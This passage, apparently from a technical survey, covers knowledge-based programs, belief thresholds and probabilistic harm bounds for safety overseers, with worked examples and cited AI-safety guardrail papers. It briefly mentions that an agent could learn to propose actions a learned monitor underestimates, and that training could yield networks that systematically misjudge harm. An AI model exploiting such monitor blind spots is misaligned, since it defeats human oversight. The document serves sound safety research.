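Other knowledge-based programs have several implementations. In an example that Knapp and colleagues discuss, an agent can't see a variable x, which starts at 0. The agent may set x to 3 if it knows that x is not 1, and may set x to 1 if it knows that x is not 3. If the program only ever sets x to 1, the agent knows that x is never 3 but can't rule out 1, so the tests allow it only to set x to 1. A program that only ever sets x to 3 is correct for the same reason. Two engineers could therefore implement the same rule correctly and produce machines that behave differently. If the designer adds an unconditional instruction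 that can set x to 1, the agent can never rule out 1, and only one implementation remains.

### Two robots on a track

Xiaowei Huang and Ron van der Meyden extend an older robot example in *The complexity of approximations for epistemic synthesis (extended abstract)*. Robot A starts at position 0 of a track numbered 0 to 10, and robot B starts at 10. They must meet at position 2 or beyond without colliding. Each has a sensor for its own position, but neither can detect the other. A "move" takes a robot one step towards the other or leaves it where it is, and a "halt" stops it permanently.

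Under the knowledge-based program, A moves until it knows that its position is at least 2, then halts. B moves as long as it knows that A will always stay to the left of the position B is about to enter, and otherwise halts. Whatever the sensors are like, A never halts before reaching position 2, because it can only know what is true, and a move by B never causes a collision. A might still run into B, depending on A's sensor, since a blind A would never halt.

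With exact sensors, A halts at position 2 and B at position 3. If the sensors can be off by at most 1, like the cart's, a reading of 2 could mean that A is at position 1, but a reading of 3 means that A is at 2, 3 or 4. So A must halt at the first reading of 3, 4 or 5. Higher readings don't occur, because the lowest possible reading at position 4 is 3, which makes A halt there if it hasn't already.

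B can rely on this. Its next position must be at least 5, so it may move only from position 6 or higher. It knows it is there when its reading is 7 or higher, and it halts at any lower reading.

A could also wait for a reading of 4. It would still halt at position 2 or beyond, but this would not implement the knowledge-based program, because at a reading of 3 A would keep moving despite knowing that it could halt. A could also then get as far as position 5, so B would have to stop one position sooner.

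| Sensors and program | A halts at reading | A ends at | B halts at reading | B ends at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact sensors | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Error of at most 1 | 3, 4 or 5 | 2 to 4 | 4, 5 or 6 | 5 to 7 |
| Error of at most 1, A waits for 4 | 4, 5 or 6 | 3 to 5 | 5, 6 or 7 | 6 to 8 |

The knowledge-based program is the same for both types of sensor. Only the tests that implement it change, so an engineer who replaces a sensor has to work out the tests again but can keep the rule.

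### Rules that no program can follow

Huang and van der Meyden also give a rule with no implementation. Alice and Bob are going on a picnic that needs both wine and cheese. Each will bring one of the two, and they can't talk beforehand. Cheese is cheaper, so each brings cheese if they know there will be wine, and otherwise brings wine.

Any ordinary program fixes what each of them brings, so it leads to a single outcome, which both can work out from the program.

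- Suppose there is wine at the picnic. Then both know beforehand that there will be wine, so under the rule both bring cheese. There is no wine, which contradicts the assumption.
- Suppose there is no wine. Then neither knows that there will be wine, so under the rule both bring wine, which is again a contradiction.

Even the sensible plan, in which Alice brings wine and Bob brings cheese, fails the check. If Alice's program is to bring wine, she knows there will be wine, so the rule requires her to bring cheese. The same thing happens with two overseers who each stand by if they know somebody will halt the machine, and otherwise halt it themselves.

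The problem can arise with only one agent. Halpern and Moses describe a sender whose messages always arrive after exactly five rounds. To avoid needless repeats, the sender follows the rule "if you know that the receiver will eventually get the message, do nothing; otherwise send it". No program can implement this rule, because a sender programmed to send the message knows that it will arrive and so should not send it, while a sender programmed never to send the message knows that it won't arrive and so should send it. Halpern, Moses and their co-authors had the rule in a draft of their textbook for several months before they noticed this.

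Safety rules can easily take this form. A prudent-sounding example is "Stop the cart unless you know that it will never reach position 8." Suppose the cart rolls steadily forward unless stopped. An overseer programmed to stop it in time knows that it will never reach 8, so it has no reason under the rule to stop the cart. If the overseer is not programmed to stop the cart, the cart will reach 8, so under the rule the overseer should stop it.

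The designer meant "unless you know that it would never reach 8 *even if you did not stop it*". The "if" of standard logic can't express this, because "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. An overseer about to stop the cart knows that "I do not stop it" is false, and so counts as knowing that anything follows from it.

Halpern and Moses instead use a counterfactual conditional, a statement about what would happen in the closest situations where the agent acted differently. These situations never occur in the program's own runs, so the model must also include runs in which the agent departs from its program. The agent then no longer knows that it will follow the program. Halpern and Moses rank the program's own runs as the most plausible, so that the agent still believes it will follow the program, and they replace the knowledge test with a test of belief. These beliefs are true as long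 as the agent follows its program. With the new test, the sender sends its message once and then stops. The designer still has to specify which departures count as closest, and Halpern and Moses say that the philosophical literature offers no guidance on that.

### When there is exactly one implementation

In *Symbolic Synthesis of Knowledge-based Program Implementations with Synchronous Semantics*, Huang and van der Meyden (2013) prove that if the agents always know the time and no test refers to the future, an implementation exists and all implementations behave alike. Their programs run for a fixed number of steps.

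The proof also shows how to build the implementation. The possible states at time 0 don't depend on the program, so the designer can evaluate the knowledge tests there and record which observations pass. Running the program for one step with those results gives the possible states at time 1. The designer evaluates the tests again in those states, and so on. Each test depends only on steps the designer has already worked out, so the circularity disappears.

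For example, the overseer of the moving cart can be given a clock. The cart starts at position 0 at time 0 and can be no further than 6 at time 6. Up to time 6, the overseer therefore knows that the cart is at 6 or lower whatever the reading, and it always signals. From time 7 the cart may be at 7 or beyond, so the overseer signals only at readings of 5 or lower. The clock prevents some needless refusals, because an overseer without one refuses at a reading of 7 even at time 6. Remembering past readings can help further. Huang and van der Meyden handle memory by adding a variable for each past observation and then applying the same construction.

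An implementation only has to act as the knowledge tests require. It doesn't have to store what the agent knows, which matters when somebody else needs that information. Van der Meyden and Vardi describe a switch with a faulty light that may be off when the switch is on. An unreliable timer may turn the switch off if the agent leaves it alone, but flipping the switch always changes its position. An agent who starts with the switch on, flips it at every step and remembers doing so always knows its position. But the program that flips the switch is a single repeated instruction with no memory, so nobody could read the switch's position from the program's state.

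They give the example of a nuclear reactor, where this would be a defect because the controller must know when radiation reaches a critical level in order to inform the operator. They fix this by also requiring the agent to report each relevant fact exactly when it knows it. The program then has to store whatever the reports depend on.

### Equivalent tests and sufficient tests

So far, an implementation has needed tests that pass exactly when the agent knows the fact. In 1998 Kai Engelhardt, van der Meyden and Moses proposed a weaker requirement, under which a test may pass only when the agent knows the fact but need not always pass then. If x is the test and "safe" is the fact, the two requirements are:

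- equivalent: x ⇔ K(safe) at every point of the model;
- sufficient: x ⇒ K(safe) at every point of the model.

A sufficient test is much easier to check. Because x depends only on the agent's local state, x ⇒ K(safe) holds throughout the model exactly when x ⇒ safe does, by the same argument that shows knowledge is necessary for action. An engineer therefore only needs to show that the test never passes in an unsafe state, which requires no reasoning about knowledge. "Signal at 4 or lower" is a sufficient test for the moving cart, as is "halt at 4 or higher" for robot A.

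A sufficient test also always exists, because a test that never passes is sufficient for any rule of this kind. With that test, the cart never moves and the overseer never clears an unsafe action. Proving that a test is sufficient therefore doesn't show that the system will do its job. Huang and van der Meyden mention a less extreme case from computer hardware, in which a protocol for keeping processors' copies of data consistent failed to act on knowledge available to it.

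With an equivalent test, the agent acts as soon as it has the information, but such a test may not exist, as in the picnic example. For most safety rules, a sufficient test prevents false clearances, and the designer then has to find one that passes as often as possible.

### Fixing the tests one at a time

Huang and van der Meyden propose a method for finding good sufficient tests. The designer puts the tests in order and starts with a model that contains more runs than the final program can produce, for example one in which every agent may take any action at any time. The first test is the one equivalent to knowledge in this large model. Choosing that test rules out some runs, and the designer uses the smaller model that remains to work out the next test. After the last test is chosen, the model contains only the runs of the finished program.

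The method is sound because removing runs from the large model to get the final one never takes away the overseer's knowledge of facts such as the cart's position. Soundness also requires K to occur only positively in the rule, which roughly means that it is not under a negation. "Act if you know that it is safe" meets this condition, but "Act if you don't know that it is unsafe" does not, because removing runs can give the overseer new knowledge of danger. Suppose position 7 is safe, 8 and 9 are unsafe, and a reading of 8 leaves all three possible in the large model. If the final program never brings the cart to 7, the overseer knows at that reading in the final model that the cart is unsafe, but a test worked out in the large model would still permit the action.

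The method solves the picnic problem, starting with Alice's test. In a model where both may bring anything, she doesn't know there will be wine, so she brings wine. This removes every run without wine, so Bob now knows there will be some, and he brings cheese. Alice and Bob can each work this out alone if they have agreed on the order. For the two overseers, the order determines who halts the machine and who stands by.

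With the robots, the method also finds tests that implement the original knowledge-based program. In the large model, A knows that it is at position 2 or beyond when its reading is 3 or higher. Fixing that test first keeps A at position 4 or lower, and B can then move at readings of 7 or higher. Fixing B's test first is also safe, but B then halts at position 10 without moving. With A's test still open, A might travel the whole track, so B never knows that a move is safe.

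### How hard it is to find an implementation

Deciding whether a knowledge-based program has an implementation is NP-complete when agents act on their current observation alone, without a clock, and the designer lists every state of the environment. A computer can check a proposed implementation fairly quickly, but every known general method for finding one can take exponential time. Huang and van der Meyden prove that the problem remains NP-hard even for one fixed program with one agent and no tests about the future. Keeping the rule simple therefore doesn't remove the difficulty, because a complicated environment is enough to cause it.

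In practice, designers describe the environment with variables instead of listing its states, and thirty on/off variables give more than a billion states. For such compact descriptions, the problem is NEXPTIME-complete, which roughly means that even checking a proposed implementation may take exponential time. Huang and van der Meyden wrote a program for this version of the problem, but it worked only on small examples.

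The ordered method takes less computation if the designer chooses the large models well. Computing knowledge is intractable in the most obvious model, which includes the runs of every program consistent with the tests fixed so far. Adding more runs, so that each open test may pass or fail afresh at every moment, reduces the computation to polynomial time in the number of listed states. However, agents know less in the larger model, so the tests may pass less often.

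Memory further increases the computation required. *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, compares checking formulas about time alone with checking formulas that also mention what agents with perfect memory know. The first problem is PSPACE-complete. The second is non-elementary in general, meaning that no fixed stack of exponentials limits the time it takes. To track what an agent knows, the checker has to track the set of states the agent considers possible, and for knowledge about knowledge it needs sets of such sets.

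Whether a program can be derived automatically also depends on the number of agents. Van der Meyden and Vardi give a procedure that finds an implementation for a single agent with perfect memory whenever one exists. No general procedure is possible for specifications that involve several agents with different information, although some special cases are solvable. Automatic design is therefore much easier for one overseer with a full log than for a panel whose members see different things.

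### Epistemic model checkers

A model checker is a program that takes a formula and a description of a system, and determines whether the formula is true in all the system's runs. An epistemic model checker also accepts formulas about knowledge. In MCK, one of the best-known, the user describes the environment's variables and how they change, gives each agent a program, and states which variables each agent observes. Every variable must have a finite range.

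*Epistemic Model Checking for Knowledge-Based Program Implementation* (Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden, 2010) uses MCK to check implementations that a person has proposed. The user replaces each knowledge test with a candidate test on local variables, and MCK checks whether the two are equivalent in the resulting system. If they are not, MCK can produce a run in which they differ, which helps the user correct the candidate. Huang and van der Meyden (2013) added automatic synthesis. The user leaves a placeholder in the program with a requirement such as "x ⇔ K(position ≤ 6)", and MCK computes the test using the step-by-step construction for agents with a clock.

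*Program Semantics and a Verification Technique for Knowledge-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Belardinelli, Boureanu and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that translates questions about programs with knowledge tests into first-order logic and passes them to general-purpose solvers. The method verifies programs but doesn't synthesise the tests.

*Model Checking and Synthesis for Optimal Use of Knowledge in Consensus Protocols* (Alpturer, Huang and van der Meyden, 2025) gives the most detailed evidence on MCK's limits. It studies groups of computers that must agree on a value even though some may crash. In the main version of the problem, all the working computers must decide in the same round, on a value that at least one computer started with. Earlier theory shows that they can do this as soon as it is common knowledge among them that some computer started with that value.

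In each round of FloodSet, a textbook protocol, every computer broadcasts all the values it has seen. If up to t computers may crash, everyone decides after t + 1 rounds. MCK showed that this is sometimes later than necessary. Three computers, of which two may crash, have the required common knowledge after two rounds instead of three. Alpturer and colleagues conjectured that n computers need only n − 1 rounds whenever t is at least n − 1. MCK confirmed this in every case it could handle, and the tests it synthesised matched. A proof by hand then established the result for all n and t.

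They also studied a variant in which each computer counts the messages it receives. A computer that receives only its own message knows that all the others have crashed, so it can decide at once. A count of two is not enough for an early decision. Computers that also remembered an earlier count could not decide any sooner.

All these systems were small. The experiments ran on a desktop computer with a limit of ten minutes per case, and some of the cases that exceeded the limit were still unfinished after two days. These are the largest cases that finished, counting computers first and possible crashes second:

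| Protocol | Checking a given program | Synthesising the tests |
|---|---|---|
| FloodSet | 6 computers, 1 crash (73 seconds) | 5 computers, 2 crashes (2 min 42 s) |
| FloodSet with a count | 4 computers, 4 crashes (28 seconds) | 4 computers, 2 crashes (2 min 1 s) |
| FloodSet with current and earlier counts | 3 computers, 3 crashes (about 4 min 25 s) | no times reported |

MCK stores sets of states as binary decision diagrams, which save space by merging identical parts of a decision tree. Alpturer and colleagues say that this technique can usually handle no more than 100 to 200 on/off variables. Much of the computation comes from the knowledge tests. For another protocol, MCK could not check the knowledge condition for three computers within ten minutes, but with a different technique it checked the ordinary requirements, which don't mention knowledge, for five computers in about two minutes.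 Alpturer and colleagues recommend synthesising tests for very small systems, using the results to guess a general pattern, checking the guess on slightly larger systems, and proving it by hand.

A designer whose system is too large for these tools has to use a simplified model. For rules in which K occurs only positively, the simplification is safe if it keeps every real run, even if it adds some impossible ones, for the same reason that the ordered method is sound. But the added runs can leave the overseer knowing very little. Suppose the cart's sensor can, very rarely, be wrong by any amount. If the model includes those errors, every position is possible at every reading, and the only sufficient test is the one that never lets the cart go.

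## Setting a belief threshold when certainty is out of reach

Rare sensor errors can rule out knowledge if they can be any size, but they have little effect on a belief rule once the designer assigns them probabilities. Suppose the cart is equally likely to be at any position from 0 to 10, and one reading in a million is a random number from −1 to 11. If the sensor reads 3, the chance that the cart is at 8 or beyond is less than one in a million. A belief rule with a threshold of 0.999 therefore permits the signal, although the knowledge rule forbids it.

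Giving up certainty can also save time. *Probable Approximate Coordination* (Livshits and Moses, 2023) studies agents who must act in a fixed order after a supervisor learns of an event. Messages take one second on average but have no maximum delay, so waiting can never guarantee that everyone has the news. To guarantee the order, the agents must pass a message down the line, which takes about 99 seconds for 99 agents. If the supervisor instead broadcasts to all of them, every message arrives within about 11.5 seconds with probability 0.999. Agents with a shared clock can then all act at 12 seconds, which counts as keeping the order because nobody acts before their predecessor.

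### One number, two requirements

A safety rule can use a figure such as 0.95 in two ways. An overall target of 0.95 requires at least 95 per cent of the cases in which the overseer acts to be safe. A belief rule with a threshold of 0.95 requires the overseer to assign a probability of at least 0.95 to safety every time it acts. An overseer can meet the target while breaking the belief rule, though people easily confuse the two.

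Zamir and Moses show this with the full version of their example, where Alice's two messages and Bob's answer are each lost with probability 0.1. Alice has a flag that is up with probability 0.5. If the flag is down, neither may fire. If it is up, they try to fire together, and the probability that both fire, given that Alice does, must be at least 0.95. Bob fires if he has received a message, and Alice fires whatever she hears back.

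| What Alice hears | Probability | Her belief that Bob is firing |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.891 | 1 |
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.99 |
| "No" | 0.009 | 0 |

Bob misses both messages only one time in a hundred, so the two fire together with probability 0.99, well above the target. Alice's belief reaches 0.95 in 0.991 of the cases in which she fires. In the other 0.009, she fires even though she is certain that Bob will not. This is rare enough that the target is still met. If she did not fire after hearing "no", the probability that both fire when she does would rise to 0.99 ÷ 0.991, or about 0.99899.

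Criminal courts apply a standard to each case. Zamir and Moses read "beyond reasonable doubt" as requiring the judge to strongly believe that the particular defendant is guilty. If the standard applied only to a court's overall record, a court with many clear-cut cases could convict a few people on weak evidence and still meet it.

### When a belief rule is enough

Zamir and Moses prove that if an overseer acts only when its belief in a fact is at least p, the fact will usually be true in at least a fraction p of those cases. They also give an exception. An agent randomly performs either action α or a different action, each with probability ½, and the fact in question is "I am not performing α". The agent doesn't know the result of its random choice, so its belief in this fact is ½ even as it performs α. Whenever it performs α, its belief therefore meets a threshold of ½ even though the fact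 is false.

That fact is contrived, but the problem also arises when an action affects what happens next. Suppose an overseer tosses a coin to decide whether to sound a "go" signal, and a worker steps onto the track whenever the signal sounds. Before the toss, the overseer's belief that the track will stay clear is ½, even though the track is never clear after a signal.

To exclude such cases, Zamir and Moses require local-state independence: given the agent's local state, whether the agent acts must carry no further information about whether the fact holds. In symbols, for every local state ℓ,

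μ(φ@ℓ | ℓ) · μ(α@ℓ | ℓ) = μ([φ ∧ α]@ℓ | ℓ).

Either of two conditions guarantees this. The first is that the agent's local state alone determines whether it acts. If the overseer always signals in a given local state, its beliefs in that state already take the worker's response into account, so it assigns probability 0 to the track staying clear. The second is that the fact is already settled when the agent acts. An overseer can therefore safely randomise whether to signal when the fact in question is where the cart is now, but it needs more care when the fact is a prediction about people who will react to the signal.

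### Meeting the target without the belief

An overseer can also meet an overall target for safe actions even though its belief that an action is safe almost never reaches that figure. Suppose the target is 95 per cent and an action is safe in 95 per cent of cases. An inspector correctly confirms that it is safe in 1 per cent of cases and sends a standard message in the rest. The overseer acts every time, so it meets the target. But after the standard message its belief is 0.94 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.9495, so its belief reaches 0.95 only in the 1 per cent of cases with a confirmation.

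Zamir and Moses use a construction of this kind to prove that the share of cases in which belief reaches the target can be arbitrarily small. It cannot be zero, at least when local-state independence holds, because if the overseer's belief were below 0.95 every time it acted, fewer than 95 per cent of its actions would be safe.

### Expected belief equals the probability of safety

Their main theorem gives the exact relation. If φ is local-state independent of α, and the agent performs α at most once in each run, then

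E[βᵢ(φ)@α | α] = μ(φ@α | α).

The left side is agent i's average degree of belief in φ at the moments when it performs α, and the right side is the probability that φ is true at those moments. The restriction to one performance per run is minor, since a designer can treat "the signal at 12:05" and "the signal at 12:10" as separate actions.

The proof sorts the cases in which the agent acts into groups, one for each local state. The model defines the agent's belief in φ at a local state as the share of all cases with that state in which φ is true. Local-state independence ensures that the share is the same among the cases in which the agent acts, so the share within each group equals the agent's belief. Averaging these shares, weighted by how often each group occurs, gives the overall share. For Alice, the average is 0.891 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.009 × 0 = 0.99, which is the probability that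 both fire.

The agent doesn't need to compute any of these beliefs. As with knowledge, the designer can ascribe them to a program that only compares a reading with a number.

Suppose the cart is equally likely to be at any position from 0 to 10, and the sensor is right 80 per cent of the time, one too low 10 per cent of the time and one too high 10 per cent of the time. If the sensor reads 7, the cart is at position 6 with probability 0.1, 7 with probability 0.8 and 8 with probability 0.1, so the overseer's belief that the cart is safe is 0.9. That belief is 1 at readings of 6 or lower and 0.1 at a reading of 8.

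Suppose the overseer signals at readings up to 7. Seven-eighths of its signals come at readings of 6 or lower and one-eighth at a reading of 7, so its average belief when signalling is (7 × 1 + 1 × 0.9) ÷ 8 = 0.9875. The only unsafe combination it clears, position 8 with a reading of 7, accounts for 1.25 per cent of its signals, so 98.75 per cent are safe, as the theorem requires.

| Overseer signals at readings up to | Lowest belief when signalling | Signals that are safe | Safe cases refused |
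|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 100% | 12.5% |
| 7 | 0.9 | 98.75% | 1.25% |
| 8 | 0.1 | 88.9% | 0% |

The overseer may signal at a reading of 7 under an overall target of 0.95 but not under a belief threshold of 0.95, which makes it refuse ten times as many safe cases. But an overall target of 0.85 would let it signal at a reading of 8, when it is 90 per cent sure that the cart is in danger, because the many signals at low readings make up for the bad ones.

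The cart produces only a few levels of belief, so many thresholds give the same program. Any threshold above 0.1 and up to 0.9 gives "signal at 7 or lower", and any higher threshold gives "signal at 6 or lower". An overall target can fall between what these two programs achieve. To meet a target of 0.99 with as few refusals as possible, the overseer would always signal at readings of 6 or lower and would signal at a reading of 7 with probability 7/9.

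### Probably approximately knowing

A very high overall target forces the agent to hold strong beliefs most of the time. Zamir and Moses prove that if φ is true in at least 1 − δε of the cases in which the agent acts, its belief in φ is at least 1 − ε in at least 1 − δ of them. When δ equals ε, a success rate of 1 − ε² implies a belief of at least 1 − ε with probability at least 1 − ε.

For example, take ε = 0.01. If 99.99 per cent of an overseer's actions are safe, its belief in safety is at least 0.99 in at least 99 per cent of them. This follows from the main theorem because the overseer's average doubt, meaning 1 minus its belief, is 0.0001. If its doubt were above 0.01 in more than 1 per cent of cases, those cases alone would push the average above 0.0001. The same success rate guarantees a belief of at least 0.999 in at least 90 per cent of cases.

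Zamir and Moses say that such an agent *probably approximately knows* the fact. The result is the probabilistic counterpart of the theorem that an agent must know any necessary condition of its action. It is weaker because the agent may still sometimes act with no belief at all in the fact, as Alice does when she hears "no".

### When the overseer's probabilities are wrong

In these theorems, a single probability distribution over runs determines both how often things happen and what the agent believes. The agent's belief is the correct posterior, the probability obtained by updating that distribution on everything in the agent's local state. The theorems give no guarantee for an overseer whose probabilities don't match the real frequencies.

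Suppose the overseer assumes that all positions are equally likely, but the cart always stops in a dip at position 8. One reading in ten is then a 7. Each time this happens, the overseer calculates a belief of 0.9 and signals. Its average belief when signalling is therefore 0.9, even though the cart is never safe when it signals. The same kind of mismatch can arise if the designer estimated the sensor's error rates from unrepresentative data, or if someone has altered the readings.

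The overseer may also be unsure where the danger begins. Suppose the state rule assumes the rail is sound up to position 7, but there is a 0.1 probability that it is weak at 7 as well, so that only positions up to 6 are safe. The overseer refuses any signal with more than a 0.05 risk of harm. At a reading of 6, the cart is at position 7 with probability 0.1. The risk is therefore 0 if the rail is sound at 7 and 0.1 if it is weak there. The weighted average is 0.01, so the overseer signals.

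If one in ten tracks like this has a weak rail, 0.01 is the right figure across all of them. But the overseer works on a single track. If its rail is weak, the risk is 0.1, twice the limit, every time the reading is 6. An average over theories can hide this, just as an overall target hides Alice's bad shots.

### A bound on harm under the true theory

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) look for an upper limit on the probability of harm under the true theory without knowing which theory is true. A theory is a complete probabilistic account of the observations that also gives a probability of harm for each action in each situation. The overseer starts with a prior probability for each theory. After each observation, it multiplies each theory's probability by the probability the theory gave that observation, then rescales the results so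 they add up to 1.

They compare the problem to a committee of wise people whose different theories fit the evidence equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote fails if that member is in the minority. Listening to whoever predicts the most harm is always safe, but it gives a far-fetched theory as much power as a plausible one. They propose listening to the most pessimistic member among those whose theories are still plausible enough.

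For each proposed action, the check works as follows:

1. Rank the theories from most to least probable, given the data so far.
2. Keep each theory whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it.
3. Calculate the probability of harm from the action under each theory kept, and take the highest.
4. Refuse the action if this figure is above a limit C.

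On the track with the doubtful rail, the weak-rail theory has probability 0.1 and ranks last, so the overseer keeps it if α is 0.1 or less. The highest risk at a reading of 6 is then 0.1, which exceeds C = 0.05, so the overseer refuses to signal. It signals only at readings of 5 or lower, where the cart is at 6 or lower and is safe under both theories. If α is 0.2, the overseer drops the weak-rail theory and signals at 6.

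The guarantee depends on the prior probability of the true theory, written P(i*). If α is smaller than δ · P(i*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds at every time and for every proposed action:

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm among the theories kept.

The proof shows that the overseer is unlikely ever to drop the true theory. Bad luck can make the data count against that theory, but seldom by much. Bengio and colleagues consider 1 ÷ (current probability of the true theory), which on average never rises from one observation to the next. They compare it to the price of a share that no investor can expect to profit from. An investor who waits for such a share to reach 100 times its purchase price has at most a 1 in 100 chance of success, since otherwise buying it would be profitable on average. By the same reasoning, the chance that the true theory's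 probability ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. If it never falls that low, the overseer keeps the true theory, because α is smaller than δ times the prior.

A simpler check works when the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution and no two theories make identical predictions. The overseer finds the theory with the highest product of probability and predicted harm and uses that theory's estimate of the risk. After enough data, this estimate is at least as high as the true risk. The result doesn't establish how much data is enough. An overseer's observations are also rarely independent, because its decisions affect what it sees next.

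### What the bound assumes

The theories the overseer considers must include the true one, with a prior above zero. Bengio and colleagues show what can go wrong otherwise, using an observer who watches tosses of a fair coin but considers only two theories, that the coin favours heads or that it favours tails by the same margin. However long the tosses continue, the observer keeps returning to near certainty in one theory and then in the other.

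The list must also be countable, meaning that one could number the theories 1, 2, 3 and so on. The designer must define harm, but the definition can be in ordinary language, with rival interpretations treated as rival theories. And the overseer must calculate the probabilities of all the theories correctly, which is rarely feasible for theories detailed enough to describe the real world.

Choosing α is also difficult, because the guarantee requires α to be below δ · P(i*), and an overseer who doesn't know which theory is true may not know its prior. If there are 1,024 equally probable theories, the prior is known to be 1/1,024, and a 95 per cent guarantee needs an α below about 0.00005. Almost any theory that the data haven't all but ruled out would then pass the test, and a single one that overstates the danger would be enough to block an action.

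### The cost in refusals

Bengio and colleagues tested the checks on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Ten yes-or-no features describe each arm, and a hidden list determines which features pay. An agent pulls arms for up to 25 steps and learns about the list from its rewards. If a reward is above a certain level, the machine explodes and the episode ends, so the most profitable arms are also the most dangerous. The hidden list has 1,024 possible versions, and each counts as a theory.

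They ran 10,000 episodes with each check. With α close to 0, the cautious check rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and the agent often died. In between, it performed much like a simpler check that averages the risk over all theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The check designed for independent data was about as conservative as the cautious check with a low α. On this task, the guarantee holds only at settings where the agent can do very little.

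A separate test, with no refusals or explosions, compared the check's estimates with the true risks. The estimates erred on the safe side, by being too high, more often than the bound guarantees. But when α was large, the check usually underestimated the risk of actions whose true probability of harm was 0.5. Its good overall record came from less dangerous actions. A designer testing such a check should therefore assess its estimates for actually dangerous actions separately.

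Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem, because a simple theory that fits all the data may still predict harm from harmless actions. They also leave open how to find the cautious theories quickly, and how to allow for errors when a neural network estimates the probabilities. An agent might learn to propose actions whose risk the network underestimates.

### Small risks add up

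The experiment also included a check that "cheated" by using the true probability of harm. Even with this check, the agent often died when the limit C was set at 0.1. An agent that takes a 0.1 risk of death at each of 25 steps has a probability of 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 0.93, of dying.

The cart has the same problem. If 98.75 per cent of signals are safe and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false clearance in 25 signals is about 27 per cent. A designer can keep that chance to 1 per cent by limiting the risk of each signal to 0.04 per cent. The overseer would then have to refuse at a reading of 7.

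A later design, described in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), treats the two limits separately. A 2025 proposal, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, had already based a system called Scientist AI on probabilities over competing theories, to avoid overconfident predictions. The 2026 paper describes how to train a neural network to approximate those probabilities. A guardrail uses the network to predict how much releasing an answer would raise the probability of a specified harm, compared with withholding it, and withholds the answer if the increase reaches a threshold. A second, system-level threshold limits the added risk from the whole series of answers. The paper notes that many individually acceptable answers could together exceed the second threshold, so a designer has to check or assume that they don't. One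 suggestion is to divide a fixed risk budget among the answers.

This guardrail uses the network's averaged prediction rather than the most pessimistic plausible theory, so its safety is relative to what the available data support. The paper leaves open whether those data are enough to reveal the relevant dangers. A designer can tighten the threshold to allow for the network's errors. For example, if the network's estimate is almost always within 0.01 of the correct posterior, an overseer who wants a risk below 0.05 should require an estimate below 0.04.

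The paper's main theorem concerns a different danger, that training might produce a network which repeatedly underestimates harm in exactly the way a harmful plan would require. It bounds the probability of this by the product of two quantities: how common such networks are among untrained networks with similar overall error, and how much training could increase their share. The paper argues that both are small because a serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. For instance, if a harm requires 10,000 misjudgements and each independently has a 1 per cent chance, the chance of them all is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰, though the theorem itself doesn't assume independence. Neither quantity can be computed directly in practice, and the theorem doesn't cover mistakes caused by missing data, which could easily affect many judgements at once.

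### Asking for help instead of refusing

An unsure overseer can sometimes defer to someone better informed. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes an agent that asks a mentor for help in unfamiliar situations, such as a robot surgeon with a human doctor on call. Under standard assumptions, the agent performs nearly as well as the mentor and gradually needs less help, even when some errors are irreparable. Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, considers an agent that has no mentor but can abstain, and proves two negative results about the conflict between exploring and staying safe.

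*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) builds the threshold into the agent's expectations. The agent's real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for a disastrous reward of −L. Once the agent regularly gets good rewards, it has little to gain from a novel plan and a lot to lose. If the value it expects from its best plan falls to −1 or lower, a mentor takes over for that step.

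This works much like a belief rule. Suppose for simplicity that a plan leads to a reward of −L at every step with probability q, and otherwise to a reward of 1 at every step. Its expected value is 1 − q(L + 1), which falls to −1, the point at which the mentor takes over, when q reaches 2 ÷ (L + 1). With L = 199, this happens once the agent's probability of disaster reaches 1 per cent.

The agent also occasionally hands control to a randomly chosen mentor, to learn from what the mentor does. The chance of starting such a spell falls from 1 in 10 at step 1,000 to 1 in 100 at step 1,000,000. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor at almost all steps. They also prove that if a sufficiently short computer program can recognise a type of event, the agent's own plans won't trigger it before a mentor has. The agent therefore avoids simple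 kinds of disaster that its mentors would never cause, without anyone having to list them. These results still require the true environment to be among those the agent considers possible, and they describe an idealised agent whose calculations no real computer could fully carry out.

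## Enforcing the rule when perception is learned

So far the designer has known how often the cart's sensor is wrong. If a camera watches the cart and a neural network turns each image into a position, engineers cannot work out the error rates from the design and have to measure them on labelled images. The network may be accurate on cloudy days but confuse position 3 with position 9 when the sun catches the lens. Once engineers have measured the errors, they can enforce the rule with a shield, a component that blocks proposed actions it cannot show to be safe enough. The shields described here assume that perception errors are accidental, so they do not protect against someone who chooses which errors to cause.

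### Partially observable decision processes

Most of this work uses a model called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It has finite sets of states, actions and observations. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a takes the system from state s to state s′, and Z(o | s) is the probability of observation o in state s. With learned perception, o is the network's output, so Z is a table of error rates that covers the camera, the lighting and the network together. The overseer cannot see the state. It keeps a belief b, which gives each state a probability, and updates it after every action and observation:

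b′(s′) = Z(o | s′) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ N,

where N is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the overseer knows that the cart is at position 6 and signals "go", which moves the cart to 7 with probability 0.5 and otherwise leaves it at 6. The sensor is still right 80 per cent of the time and one too low 10 per cent of the time. If it now reads 6, position 6 gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and position 7 gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The overseer's belief that the cart is at 7 is therefore 0.05 ÷ (0.4 + 0.05), or about 0.11.

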